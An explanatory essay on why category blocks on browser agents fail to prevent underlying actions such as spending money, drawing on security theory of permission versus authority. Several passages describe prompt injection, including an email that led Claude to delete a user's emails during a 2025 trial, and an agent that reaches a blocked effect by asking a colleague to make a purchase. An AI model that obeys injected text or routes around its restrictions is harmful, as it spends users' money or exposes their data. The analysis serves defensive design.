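# When blocking categories of websites fails to block the underlying action

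## How web agents are restricted by site

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser on someone's behalf, opening pages, clicking buttons, and filling in and submitting forms. Companies that sell these agents, and organisations whose staff use them, often block them from visiting particular websites or whole categories of website, such as banks. They usually do this to prevent something the agent might do there, such as spending the user's money, but the agent can often do the same thing on a site they haven't blocked.

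### How a browser agent reads and acts

A browser agent is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot with a search function finds and summarises web pages, while a browser agent also operates them. *GapLeak* (2026), a paper on the privacy risks of web agents, describes the cycle these agents share. Software around the model captures the current state of the browser and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model chooses the next action, such as clicking a link. The software performs the action and captures the resulting page, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

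Some agents take a screenshot of the page, and the model works out the coordinates to click. Others use text taken from either the page's underlying code or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes up more than a hundred lines of page code but only two lines of the accessibility tree. Each of those two lines is numbered, so the model can fill in the field by naming only element 39 and the text to type.

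Both methods miss things. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on telling web agents apart, points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button far down the page, while an agent working from text may find it at once. But Vardanyan found that the accessibility tree can hide controls that a site's developers never labelled. Some products combine both methods.

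A web agent's model outputs simple commands, such as clicking on a spot or typing text into a field. A click that opens the next page of search results has the same form as a click that places an order. Ordinary software can check a page's address without understanding its content, which makes the site an obvious basis for rules.

The rules matter more because many agents work inside accounts where the user has already signed in. Some agents open their own browser, while others are extensions, small add-on programs that run in the user's existing browser. Websites recognise a signed-in user by cookies, pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of extension-based agents, explains that they inherit these cookies. Such an agent cannot open the browser's store of saved passwords, but it can use open sessions and sign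 in to other sites through the browser's autofill. Websites treat its clicks as the user's.

Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude AI models operate Google's Chrome browser, uses the user's existing logins by design. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, explains that many workplace tools, such as internal dashboards, older systems and suppliers' portals, have no direct connection to Claude, so Claude reaches them through the browser. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, published by Anthropic the same month, describes a user who needs invoices from several suppliers' portals for a budget spreadsheet. Claude opens the tabs, reads each invoice and builds the spreadsheet. Without the user's logins, an agent would stop at the first sign-in page.

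Anthropic also offers a separate browser, built into its desktop app, that does not touch the user's own tabs or logins. But once the user signs in to an account in that browser, the account stays available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

People restrict web agents partly because the agents make mistakes on their own. Anthropic warns on its *Claude in Chrome* product page that Claude may hallucinate, meaning generate something false and treat it as fact, and so take actions the user did not intend. Agents also complete steps that the user would have wanted to review first. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) recounts a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, in which testers told it to buy an Apple Watch from a counterfeit Walmart shop. On some attempts, Comet entered the browser's stored address and card details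 and placed the order within seconds, without checking with the user. The error was not purely the agent's, since the shop was fraudulent, but this ordinary kind of fraud also catches people.

Prompt injection is a different danger, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of the product's first trial, describes one attack that worked before the company added new defences. In a malicious email, the attacker posed as an employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and added that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude, which was processing the inbox, deleted the user's emails.

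The attack works because agents read a page without the browser's information about where its content came from. Iqbal cites measurements that found third-party content, such as advertisements and embedded tools, on 92% of pages. The browser tracks which site a frame came from and stops code from one site acting on another. But the model receives the page as a screenshot or a run of text, in which an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just words. If the model follows an instruction in the advertisement, it acts with the user's logins in any tab it can reach, and the browser's barriers between sites no longer help.

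Developers have greatly reduced the danger of prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests for the August 2025 trial, which used 123 test cases, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By August 2026 Anthropic was using a harder set of attacks from professional testers. Those that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with no additional safeguards, and never with the full set, which includes a classifier that checks each action before it runs. Against another model, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded even with the full set. The two sets of tests differ, so the figures do not form a single trend, but attacks clearly succeed less often than they did. No developer promises to stop every attack, and OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

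A site restriction is an attractive defense against both dangers because it does not depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of a to-do list containing invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and paste them into the document. If software outside the model blocks the bank's website, the agent cannot fetch the statements from there, even if it tries to follow the hidden instructions. The block also stops an agent that tries to open the bank's website by mistake.

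### Deny-lists, allow-lists and category blocks

A deny-list forbids the sites on it and permits all others, while an allow-list permits only the sites on it. (Anthropic calls them blocklists and allowlists.) An agent can therefore visit a site that nobody has considered under a deny-list, but not under an allow-list.

A category block is a deny-list defined by kind of site rather than by individual address. The person who sets the rule chooses a category such as "financial services" or "adult content", and the block covers every site that a person or a piece of software has labelled as belonging to it. If the labelling has missed a small credit union, the agent can still open its website, even though it clearly belongs to the category.

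The check can be built into the extension itself. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, one of the permissions the extension requests on installation lets Claude intervene when it detects that the user is on a high-risk website. A check placed there can distinguish the agent from the user. In the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app, for instance, a user who types in a blocked address still sees the page, with a banner saying it is blocked, but Claude's tools stop working on it.

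An organisation can also block sites at the network level with a proxy, a server that passes on the organisation's web traffic and can refuse connections to listed sites. The proxy runs outside the agent, so nothing the model reads or decides can change it. This fits the view of Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent and argues that program code should enforce an agent's safety limits because the model's own reasoning is too easy to mislead. The drawback is that an agent running as an extension shares the browser with its user, so a proxy that blocks the agent from the bank's site will normally block employees too, unless the agent has its own machine or browser.

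Anthropic sets default categories for everyone. According to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, administrators of business accounts have been able to add their own allow-lists and deny-lists since 18 December 2025. An administrator's deny-list adds to the default categories, and the same lists apply to the extension and the built-in browser. Anthropic advises organisations in its *Claude in Chrome admin controls* to start with a restrictive allow-list and widen it as they gain confidence. If an organisation has switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, Claude can't open any site, even after an administrator enables the extension, until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default.

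All these lists control only which addresses the agent's browser may open, so they don't affect information that reaches the model another way. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, on 5 November 2026 the company began a trial of Personal Finance, which lets American subscribers link their bank, card, loan and investment accounts to Claude, see their balances and ask about their own money. Claude can then answer a question about last month's spending without opening the bank's website in a browser.

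### What Claude in Chrome blocks

Anthropic has restricted Claude in Chrome both by site and by action, and has changed both sets of rules as the product grew. When the trial began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, Anthropic blocked Claude from websites in "certain high-risk categories such as financial services, adult content, and pirated content". These categories probably serve different purposes. Blocking banks protects the user's account from the agent, while blocking pirated-content sites more plausibly protects the agent from what it might read there.

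Claude later stopped blocking financial sites and instead asked users for permission. By July 2026, Travis Media's independent review, *Claude for Chrome* (2026), described adult and pirated-content sites as blocked outright and financial sites as open once the user explicitly granted access. Anthropic gave the same account on its safety page in late November 2026. Yet earlier that month, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed financial services, banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. Anthropic probably had not updated the troubleshooting page, since the July review already described the newer rule.

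Even within the categories it means to block, Anthropic does not claim to block every site. Below the list of categories on its safety page, the company writes, "It's unlikely that we've captured all sites in these categories", and asks users to report omissions.

Anthropic also prohibits Claude from taking some actions, whatever the site. As of November 2026, the prohibited actions in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* include making purchases or financial transactions, executing trades, creating accounts and handling sensitive card data. These prohibitions apply "regardless of permissions", so Claude may not buy anything on a shop's website even if the user has given it full permission to act there.

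Other pages from the same months put the rule on purchases differently. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude "still asks" before making a purchase, which implies that the user can approve it. According to the product page in late November, purchases and financial actions likewise "wait for you". The safety page of the same date has a shorter list of prohibitions, which covers stock trading and investment transactions but not ordinary purchases. Anthropic also reminds users there that they remain responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them. An out-of-date page is unlikely to explain the difference, because the guide with the outright ban was current in both August and November. The documents therefore leave it unclear whether Claude will refuse to make an ordinary purchase or ask first. In both versions, though, the rule applies to purchases on any kind of site.

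The list of actions has changed too. In August 2026 Anthropic prohibited Claude from permanently deleting files and emails. By November it allowed permanent deletion with the user's explicit permission. The guide's ban on purchases did not change.

Most people who want to restrict an agent have fewer controls available than Anthropic does. Suppose a user wants an agent that never spends money. The agent runs as an extension in the user's own browser, and the only control is a list of forbidden sites, so the user blocks the category "financial services". The sites are labelled accurately, and the block covers the user's bank, broker and card companies, so the agent can't transfer money or buy shares on those sites. But the browser is also signed in to an online shop where the user has saved a card. The shop sells goods such as printers, so no sensible labelling scheme would file it under financial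 services. If the user asks the agent to replace a broken printer, the agent can open the shop's page and press "buy", because the list doesn't block the shop.

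## Site, category, action and effect

A rule for a web agent can refer to a site, a category of sites, an action or an effect. The user who blocked "financial services" wanted an agent that spends no money, but the rule covers only a category of sites. Someone who blocks a category uses sites and their labels as a stand-in for the actions and effects they want to prevent.

### What a rule can refer to

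A site is an address that software can compare with a list. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a guide for companies whose staff use its Codex agent, defines this address as the site's origin, which an administrator enters as a protocol (usually HTTPS), a host (the name of the server) and a port. The same rule applies to every page at that origin. A shop's returns policy and its checkout often share an origin, in which case a rule cannot allow one and block the other.

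A category is a label that a person or program attaches to sites. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Can I Find a Complete List of PAN-DB URL Filtering Categories?* defines more than 70 labels for the company's firewalls, which filter traffic on an organisation's network. The "Financial Services" label covers online banking, loans, mortgages, debt management, card companies and insurers. It doesn't cover brokerages and trading sites, which seem to belong under "Stock Advice and Tools", or cryptocurrency exchanges, which have their own label. If the user in the printer example blocked only "Financial Services" under these definitions, the agent could still open the broker's website.

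An action is a step the agent takes, but it can be described at several levels. In *ceLLMate* (2025), Meng, Feng and colleagues present a system for restricting browser agents and point out that rules about the lowest level make little sense. A click at the point (246, 1023) may open an email on one page and delete it on another. When they forbade the command that opens a particular site, the agent still got there by clicking a search result. They prefer rules about the request the browser sends to the site's server after the click, because a request has a stable meaning. For example, a request to add a login key to an account looks the same to the server whichever button triggered it.

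Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between what people want to forbid and what software can check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why the gap is so wide for agents. An ordinary computer has layers, each with its own checks. The operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a sentence such as "replace the broken printer" directly into clicks, with no layer in between that checks purchases.

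An effect is the change in the world that a rule is meant to prevent. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them, separates what an agent has learned from what it has changed outside itself. Fetching a web page changes nothing outside the agent. So reading the price of a printer has no effect on the user's money, but ordering the printer spends it.

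A single rule can refer to a site, an action and the size of an effect at once. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that may check out on Amazon only if the total is under 50 dollars. OpenAI's guide lists separate permissions for actions such as uploading files, downloading files and using the browser's developer tools, but it lists none for purchases.

Actions are closer to effects than sites are, but the same action can still have different effects. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) describe an agent asked to buy something from a shop that automatically adds a warranty to the basket. Pressing "checkout" is the right step for the task, but it also buys a warranty the user never asked for. In their tests, an undefended agent ended with an unwanted outcome in 29.5% of 88 tasks that each contained one deceptive design, and in 54.4% of 68 tasks that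 contained several.

This makes it hard to sort actions into safe and dangerous ones by type. *WebOperator* (2025), a method for letting agents explore websites before they commit to a plan, treats ticking a checkbox as safe and submitting a form as destructive. *WebGuard* (2025), which trains models to rate the risk of an agent's next step, rates adding an item to a basket as low risk and sending an email as high risk. These ratings make sense for each step alone, but ticking a box may change what it costs to submit the form later.

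### The four combinations

Suppose a category block is meant to prevent money from leaving the user's account, and every site is labeled correctly. Each site is either in the blocked category or outside it, and the agent's action there either spends money or doesn't.

| | Money leaves the account | No money leaves the account |
|---|---|---|
| **Site in the category** | Paying a bill on the bank's website. The block prevents this, as the user intended. | Checking the balance on the bank's website. The block prevents this too, though it costs nothing. |
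| **Site outside the category** | Buying food from a grocery shop. The block permits this, though the user wanted to forbid it. | Comparing two printers on a review site. The block permits this, as the user intended. |

Blocking a category of websites is a good substitute for blocking an action when the agent would take that action almost only on those sites and do little else there. Payments don't fit this pattern, because people do a lot on bank websites besides paying and make most of their payments elsewhere.

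The user will probably find out about the two errors at different times. An agent that can't check the balance reports that it can't open the page, and the user learns at once that the rule is too broad. But an agent that buys groceries reports success, so a user who wasn't watching may not notice the error until the charge appears on the card statement.

Blocking more categories stops more unwanted actions, but it also stops harmless ones. If the user also blocks "Shopping", the grocery order fails, but so does a lot of harmless research, because Palo Alto Networks includes sites that collect and monitor prices in that category. The agent then can't look at price comparisons, so it isn't much help in choosing a printer.

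### How an online card payment works

An agent can take money out of a bank account without visiting the bank's website by paying with a card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of the payment systems behind shops that advertise through spam, describes five parties to every payment on the Visa and Mastercard networks: the cardholder, the cardholder's bank, the card network, the merchant's bank and the merchant. If the agent orders the printer, the payment involves all five.

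1. The agent types the card details into the shop's payment form, or selects a card the shop already has, and presses "buy".
2. The shop sends the card details and the price to its own bank, usually through a payment processor, a company that handles these messages for banks and merchants.
3. The merchant's bank uses the card network to reach the bank that issued the card, which it can identify from the opening digits of the card number. It asks that bank to authorise the amount.
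4. The user's bank decides, often within moments. It can consider the size of the payment, the money available, the country and the merchant's line of business. If it approves, it puts a hold on the money, so that the user can't spend it on something else.
5. The approval travels back through the network and the merchant's bank to the shop, which confirms the order.
6. Later, often about a day later, the banks settle. The user's bank transfers the money to the merchant's bank, which pays it into the shop's account after deducting fees. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which does research for the US Congress, puts the whole process at one to three business days.

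The agent takes part only in step 1. *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, a guide for merchants from the Visa-owned company Verifi, describes authorisation, which begins with the payment form, as the only stage that directly involves the customer. After that, the computers of the shop, the processor, the card network and the banks exchange messages with each other. These messages don't pass through the user's browser or a proxy on the user's network, so a list of forbidden sites can't block them.

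Exceptions make the block less predictable. Some of the shops that McCoy and colleagues studied sent customers to a separate billing site to pay. If a shop sends the agent to PayPal, the block may well stop the purchase, because Palo Alto Networks gives PayPal as an example of a financial-services site. So does Proofpoint's *Web Categorization Categories*, a similar list from another security company.

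The user's bank can also ask for additional authentication before deciding whether to approve a card payment, according to an outline by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. If the request appears in the browser as a page from the bank, the category block may stop the page from loading and so prevent the payment. If the bank sends a code to the user's phone instead, the block doesn't affect the request, but the user finds out that someone is trying to pay.

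So a block on financial sites prevents some online purchases. Whether it prevents a particular purchase depends on how the shop takes payment and how cautious the user's bank is, and the person who wrote the rule controls neither.

### Hard cases for "money leaving the account"

The phrase is hard to apply even to a card payment. After step 4 the bank is holding the money but has not yet moved it. McCoy and colleagues note that the merchant can choose never to collect, in which case the hold expires and the cardholder gets the money back. Strictly, then, the effect occurs at settlement, perhaps a day after the agent pressed "buy". (With a credit card, the bank's money moves and the user's debt grows.) A check at settlement would come too late to stop the agent, so a workable rule has to stop the step that commits the money, even though the money moves afterwards.

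The following cases are harder. In each, the agent has opened no bank's website.

*A card stored with a shop.* Visa's guide *Improving Authorization Management for Transactions with Stored Credentials* (2017) defines a stored card as one that a merchant keeps for future purchases. This includes a card that a hotel keeps on a guest's membership profile, but not one it keeps for a single reservation. When the agent presses the button to order with a stored card, it causes the same effect as it would with a typed number. The bank holds the money at once and transfers it at settlement. The guide describes such a payment as "cardholder-initiated", and since the shop sees only a click from a signed-in customer, it will presumably treat the agent's click as the user's. The agent never handles the card number, so a rule against entering card details would not apply.

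A free trial separates the action, signing up, from its effect, a later charge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, warns that free trials usually require a card number so that the company can charge customers who don't cancel in time. According to Visa's guide, a merchant that stores a card when nothing is due only asks the bank to verify the account. The money leaves when the trial ends, and by then the agent that signed up may not be running. Mastercard's *Cardholder and Merchant Initiated Payments* classifies such subscription charges as merchant-initiated, meaning that the cardholder takes no active part in them.

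The agent seems to have caused the charge. The company made the charge and the user could have cancelled, but the agent's sign-up was the last step anyone had to take for the money to leave, and the FTC describes companies that treat a customer's silence as permission to charge. A check on the amount due would have missed the charge on both dates, because nothing was due when the agent signed up, and the agent took no action when the payment came due.

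A guaranteed hotel booking is similar, except that whether it costs money depends more on the user. After the agent books, the hotel may charge a penalty, but only if the user doesn't turn up.

Buying a gift card with the user's bank card is an ordinary purchase. The agent causes the effect, which occurs on the usual schedule, although the user still has the value in another form. When the agent spends a gift card, no money leaves the user's account, because it left when the user bought the card or, if the card was a present, was never there. On the strict definition, the agent has therefore caused no effect. But the user has less to spend as soon as the shop reduces the card's balance at the agent's request.

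If the agent books a flight entirely with loyalty points, no money moves, but the agent causes the airline to reduce the points balance. Whether that counts as spending depends on what the user was trying to protect. Palo Alto Networks settled a similar question for its gambling category by covering sites that deal in "real and/or virtual money". A spending rule likewise needs to specify whether it covers points. If the airline also charges a cash fee to a stored card, the booking moves money as well.

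When the agent places an order payable on delivery, there is no card, authorisation or hold. The effect occurs later, when the user pays the courier. Because the user makes that payment and may be able to refuse it, the agent directly causes a demand for money and only indirectly causes its loss. But if the shop's terms bind the buyer from the moment of ordering, the user already owes the money when the courier arrives.

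The agent emails a colleague and asks them to buy the printer. The effect occurs when the colleague's order goes through, and only if they pay with money that the rule protects. A purchase on the company's card breaks a company's rule against spending, but a purchase with the colleague's own money doesn't touch the user's account until the colleague asks to be repaid. The agent's request and the colleague's decision both cause the payment. The colleague's decision is a real safeguard if they know that an AI system wrote the request, but a weaker one if the email came from the user's own address and looks like an ordinary request from the user.

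A user could improve on "no money may leave the account" by saying that the agent must not commit them to any payment, now or later, or use up anything of theirs that has value. That covers the trial, the gift card, the points and the delivery. For the email, the user still needs to decide separately what the agent may ask other people to do.

### Three ways a category block fails

Only some of the unwanted purchases made under a category block result from gaps in the list, though people tend to describe them all that way. Improving the list can prevent only that group.

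The label is often wrong or missing, as with the small credit union that an agent can still open. *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2020) studied 13 services that label websites, using a list of 4.4 million domains from 2019. McAfee and FortiGuard had labels for about 94% of the domains, while OpenDNS, which relied on volunteers, had labels for 15%.

Coverage can be much worse for obscure sites, such as a small lender's. OpenDNS had labelled 78% of the thousand most popular domains, but only 9% of those ranked between 100,000 and one million.

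A labelled site may have the wrong label. In an experiment by Vallina and colleagues, people labelling sites by hand disagreed in 35.5% of cases. The researchers also found that subdomains, the separately named parts of a larger site, nearly always carried the larger site's label, whatever they contained. A business that runs its website on a blogging platform may therefore be labelled "blogs". Even the published definitions can mislead. Proofpoint excludes brokerage sites from "Financial Services" and then gives Fidelity, a large American broker, as an example of the category.

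Better labelling slowly reduces this kind of failure, and perfect labelling would eliminate it. Palo Alto Networks lets anyone look up a site's categories and request a change. Vallina and colleagues rechecked 1,000 domains that each service had left unlabelled, and found that McAfee had since labelled 88 of them, FortiGuard 53 and OpenDNS 2. The study is several years old, and automated labelling has probably improved since.

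Even perfect labels would not have stopped the printer order, because the shop is outside the blocked category and still offers the action the user wanted to prevent. Adding "Shopping" to the block would still leave many places to spend money, because Palo Alto Networks reserves that label for sites that mainly sell a variety of goods online. It files a cosmetics company that also takes orders under cosmetics. Home Depot, which sells building supplies, is under "Home and Garden", the airline JetBlue under "Travel", Spotify under "Streaming Media", and the Red Cross, which takes donations, under "Society".

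The companies that drew up these categories had other purposes in mind. Proofpoint recommends grouping "Financial Services" with health and legal sites under "Privacy", because traffic to them may contain sensitive personal information, and puts "Shopping" under "Productivity". Palo Alto Networks' *Advanced URL Filtering* suggests using the financial category to exempt employees' banking traffic from decryption by the company's firewall. These are good reasons to keep a list of banks, but they don't require identifying the sites where people can spend money.

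Blocking a new category, "sites that accept payment", would catch the printer shop, but it would also stop the agent from reading most airline, newspaper, charity and restaurant sites. The printer order would move out of the bottom left of the table, and a lot of harmless reading would move into the top right. This happens because one site offers both reading and buying, and a label on the whole site can't separate them. A rule about the action, such as Anthropic's ban on purchases on every site, can block the buying and still allow the reading. That ban would have covered the printer shop without anyone having to label it.

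The email to the colleague is another kind of failure, because the agent never presses "buy" on any site. It asks an intermediary, here a person, who produces the effect by making the purchase. Labeling sites correctly doesn't prevent this, and neither does banning the agent from making purchases, since it makes none. An administrator could block web-based email, which is a category in both Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint. But the agent would then be unable to read a supplier's message or answer a customer, and colleagues also take requests through chat programs and internal forms. In many offices, passing a request to the person who does the buying is the approved procedure, and the company may want the agent to follow it, provided the buyer knows where the request came from.

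### Where visiting the site is itself the harm

A category block works well when the agent causes the effect by opening the page. Proofpoint's malware category includes "drive-by infection sites", which can infect a computer when someone merely visits them. Keeping the agent from opening the page prevents the infection. Every visit to such a site belongs in the top left of the table.

Blocking also works for other categories in which the harm starts with access to the page. Palo Alto Networks says it created its "Extremism" category partly for schools, because the law in some places may prohibit them from allowing access to such sites. A school would then break the law by making the page available, whatever the pupil or agent does next. Blocking sites known for malicious content also protects an agent from prompt injection on those sites, because the injection starts when the agent reads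 the page.

Bank websites can belong here too, for a user with a different aim. Anthropic warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and that whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. If the user wants to keep their finances out of that record, checking the balance is no longer harmless, as it was in the table, because the figure enters the conversation as soon as the agent looks at the page. *Revisable by Design* counts fetching a page as changing nothing in the outside world, which is right for a rule about spending but not for one about secrecy. Blocking the bank's website keeps the agent from reading the bank's pages, even though it doesn't keep the agent from spending money.

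Blocks of this kind still depend on correct labels, and some harmful sites don't last long enough to be labelled. Proofpoint says that phishing sites, which imitate reputable ones to collect people's details, are typically so short-lived that it can't keep examples of them in its list. Palo Alto Networks partly addresses this problem with a category for any domain registered in the last 32 days, which it advises customers to block before knowing what the site contains.

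Blocking a bank's website may also fail to keep the user's balance secret, because the balance may appear elsewhere. If the bank emails monthly statements, an agent working in the user's inbox can read the balance there. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. If the user stays signed out of both the bank and the inbox in that profile, the agent can't read the balance in either place.

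## Permission, authority and the number of routes

An agent can learn a user's bank balance from an emailed statement without ever having access to the account. The bank reads the account and emails the statement, and the agent reads the email. Computer scientists were describing this pattern in the 1970s, and they now use "permission" for what a program may do and "authority" for what it can cause.

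### What Alice can do for Bob

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes between a program's permissions and its authority. Permissions are the actions the program may perform on things it can access directly, while authority is all the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

In one example, two programs, Alice and Bob, run on a Unix computer that has a file listing its users' accounts. Alice may read the file and send messages to Bob, but Bob may not read the file. If Alice reads it and sends Bob the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and Alice is acting as his proxy. Neither program has broken the system's rules. Bob's authority depends both on the permissions that let Alice read the file and message him, and on what Alice does. If she never forwards the text, Bob learns nothing, even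 though the permissions are the same.

Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. Earlier models could determine whether a user might obtain the right to read a file, but Bishop and Snyder pointed out that a user who can never obtain the right may still get the information. They call a transfer de jure when the user reads the file by right, and de facto when the user gets the contents, usually with other people's help, without necessarily having the right. They use "authority" for the direct right, which is roughly what Miller and Shapiro call permission. In their example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but they share a mailbox, so Baker asks Charlie to copy the file into it and reads the copy. Having the copy is slightly worse than having the right, since Charlie may leave something out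 and Baker won't see later changes.

Bishop and Snyder chose the Latin terms to avoid the "pejorative connotations" of calling some transfers unauthorised. The same caution should apply to describing what web agents do, because an agent that buys a printer from a shop outside the blocked category has not violated the list.

The two kinds of transfer can also combine. A third user, Abel, has the right to take over Baker's rights. Abel takes the right to read the mailbox and then sees the copy, which Charlie may have meant only for Baker. Similarly, a user might save a card with a shop for convenience and later install an agent that inherits the signed-in session. The agent can then use the card, although the user never decided to give it a card.

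Bishop and Snyder wrote about information, but Miller and Shapiro's definition covers any effect, including a payment. When the agent orders the printer, its own permissions only let it open the shop's pages and send requests to the shop. It has no permission over the bank account, but it has authority to spend from it, because the shop and the bank carry out the payment after it presses "buy".

A site block removes permissions, but the user is worried about authority. Removing the agent's permission to open the bank's pages protects the user's money only if the agent needs that permission to spend it, and the agent didn't need it to buy the printer.

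Miller and Shapiro add that permission depends on the system being considered, whereas authority does not. In the browser, the printer order is one more request to a permitted site, while in the shop's own software, placing an order is a permission that belongs to the customer's account and that the shop could withhold. Either way, the order spends money. A browser rule can withdraw only the permissions that the browser controls, and spending money is not one of them.

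Specialists still have trouble with the distinction between permission and authority. In *Permity*, a thread on a computer-security mailing list, Nicol (2026) proposed a new word to cover both terms because they are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. The computer scientist Alan Karp replied with the example of a home page. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the page's file, but the server shows its contents to anyone who requests the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

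Karp also observed that a program's authority changes when something it relies on starts behaving differently, even if the program's permissions stay the same. For example, if the printer shop stops requiring the card's security code, which the agent doesn't have, the agent can now spend money there even though the user's list of blocked sites hasn't changed.

### An answer of "no" or "maybe"

To work out exactly what an agent could cause, someone would have to know how every site and person it can reach will behave. Miller and Shapiro describe a cheaper method that ignores behaviour. The analyst looks at the arrangement of permissions and asks whether any chain of permitted interactions connects Bob to the file. If there is no such chain, Bob can't get the contents whatever the other programs do, and the answer is a reliable "no". If there is a chain, the answer is "maybe", because the programs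 along it may or may not pass the contents on. The method is conservative, meaning that it may overstate what Bob can do but won't understate it. (It leaves aside covert channels, in which programs communicate by means the system never intended for that purpose.)

Information can't always pass between things that look connected, because files can't copy themselves. Bishop and Snyder showed that if the only chain between a user and some information runs through two files in a row, with no active party between them to read one and write to the other, the information can't get through. A web agent is this kind of active party. A card number in an old email and an empty payment form on a shop's website have no connection until something can read the email and type into the form. Installing an agent can therefore create routes between things that were already there.

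It is almost always uncertain whether an agent under a deny-list can spend money, because the agent is allowed to open any shop the list omits, and that shop may charge the card. An agent with no internet access and no way to send a message clearly couldn't spend money, but it also couldn't do much for its user.

Knowing how the intermediaries behave can rule out a route that the connections alone leave possible. In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, Cassie wants Q, who has secret clearance, to send information to Bond, who has top-secret clearance, without Bond being able to send anything back. She connects them only through a small relay. From the connections alone, we can't rule out that the relay passes Bond something he could use to reply. But anyone who reads the relay's few lines of code can rule out a reply, because the relay only accepts whole numbers from Q and lets Bond read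 them.

A user can sometimes reason like this about payments. If the printer shop requires a code sent to the customer's phone for every order, and the agent can't read the phone, the agent can't complete a purchase there alone. If the colleague who does the buying always phones to check, an email from the agent isn't enough to get an order placed.

Cassie has an advantage over the user, though, because she built the relay herself. Miller and Shapiro recommend judging possible adversaries by the arrangement alone, and relying on behaviour only when there is reason to trust it. The user can't read the shop's code, and the shop can change it without telling them. Nor can the user infer how one shop will behave from how another does.

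A "maybe" means that the agent may be able to spend money, or that the arrangement is safe because of behaviour the method ignores. Miller and Shapiro complain that researchers had "proved" some security policies impossible by treating every program as hostile, even though ordinary programs had already enforced those policies.

### What nobody can decide in general

A theorem by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) seems to make even this kind of analysis hopeless. *Protection in Operating Systems* represents a computer's permissions as a table. Each row belongs to a user or program, each column to something it might use, such as a file, and each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The question is whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right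 to a cell that didn't already contain it, which the paper calls a leak.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses the commands to imitate an arbitrary computer program. A line of users represents the program's memory, and the rights in their cells represent the symbols stored there. One particular right leaks if and only if the program reaches its final state. Since no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will reach its final state, none can decide whether a right will leak.

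Miller and Shapiro explain in a footnote that the theorem shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design a protection system for which it is undecidable whether a right will leak. Researchers have shown that the question is decidable for at least three protection systems, so the theorem does not mean, as people often think, that nobody can ever decide it.

Harrison and his co-authors had tried to prevent this misunderstanding. They compared their result with one about grammars, the formal rules that define programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular language's grammar is unambiguous. Harrison and his co-authors also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in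 *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected errors in two of the paper's secondary arguments, including one about these simple systems, but the main theorem still holds.

In *Foundational Results*, a chapter of his computer security textbook, Bishop contrasts the theorem with another result from 1976. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. Bishop and Snyder built on that system, and their test for de facto transfers is just as fast.

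So undecidability doesn't explain why site blocks fail. If someone had a complete map of the shops, payment services and cards that an agent can reach today, a computer could search it for routes quickly. But nobody has that map, and it would change whenever a shop opened or the user saved a card. A finding of "no leak" wouldn't be enough either, because the 1976 question is about rights, and Alice can send Bob the whole file without his gaining the right to read it.

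The paper advises that before testing whether a right is safe to grant, the person granting it should leave out of the table anyone who could pass the right on but whom they trust not to. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe". For a web agent, that means leaving out the user, who can always spend their own money, and perhaps a colleague whose job is to check purchase requests.

### Counting the routes

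A route is a sequence of permitted steps that ends in the effect. A graph of the routes to a payment has a point for each shop, payment service and card, with arrows showing where each can pass a request. Each path along the arrows from the agent to the loss of money is a route. Blocking something removes its point and every path through it.

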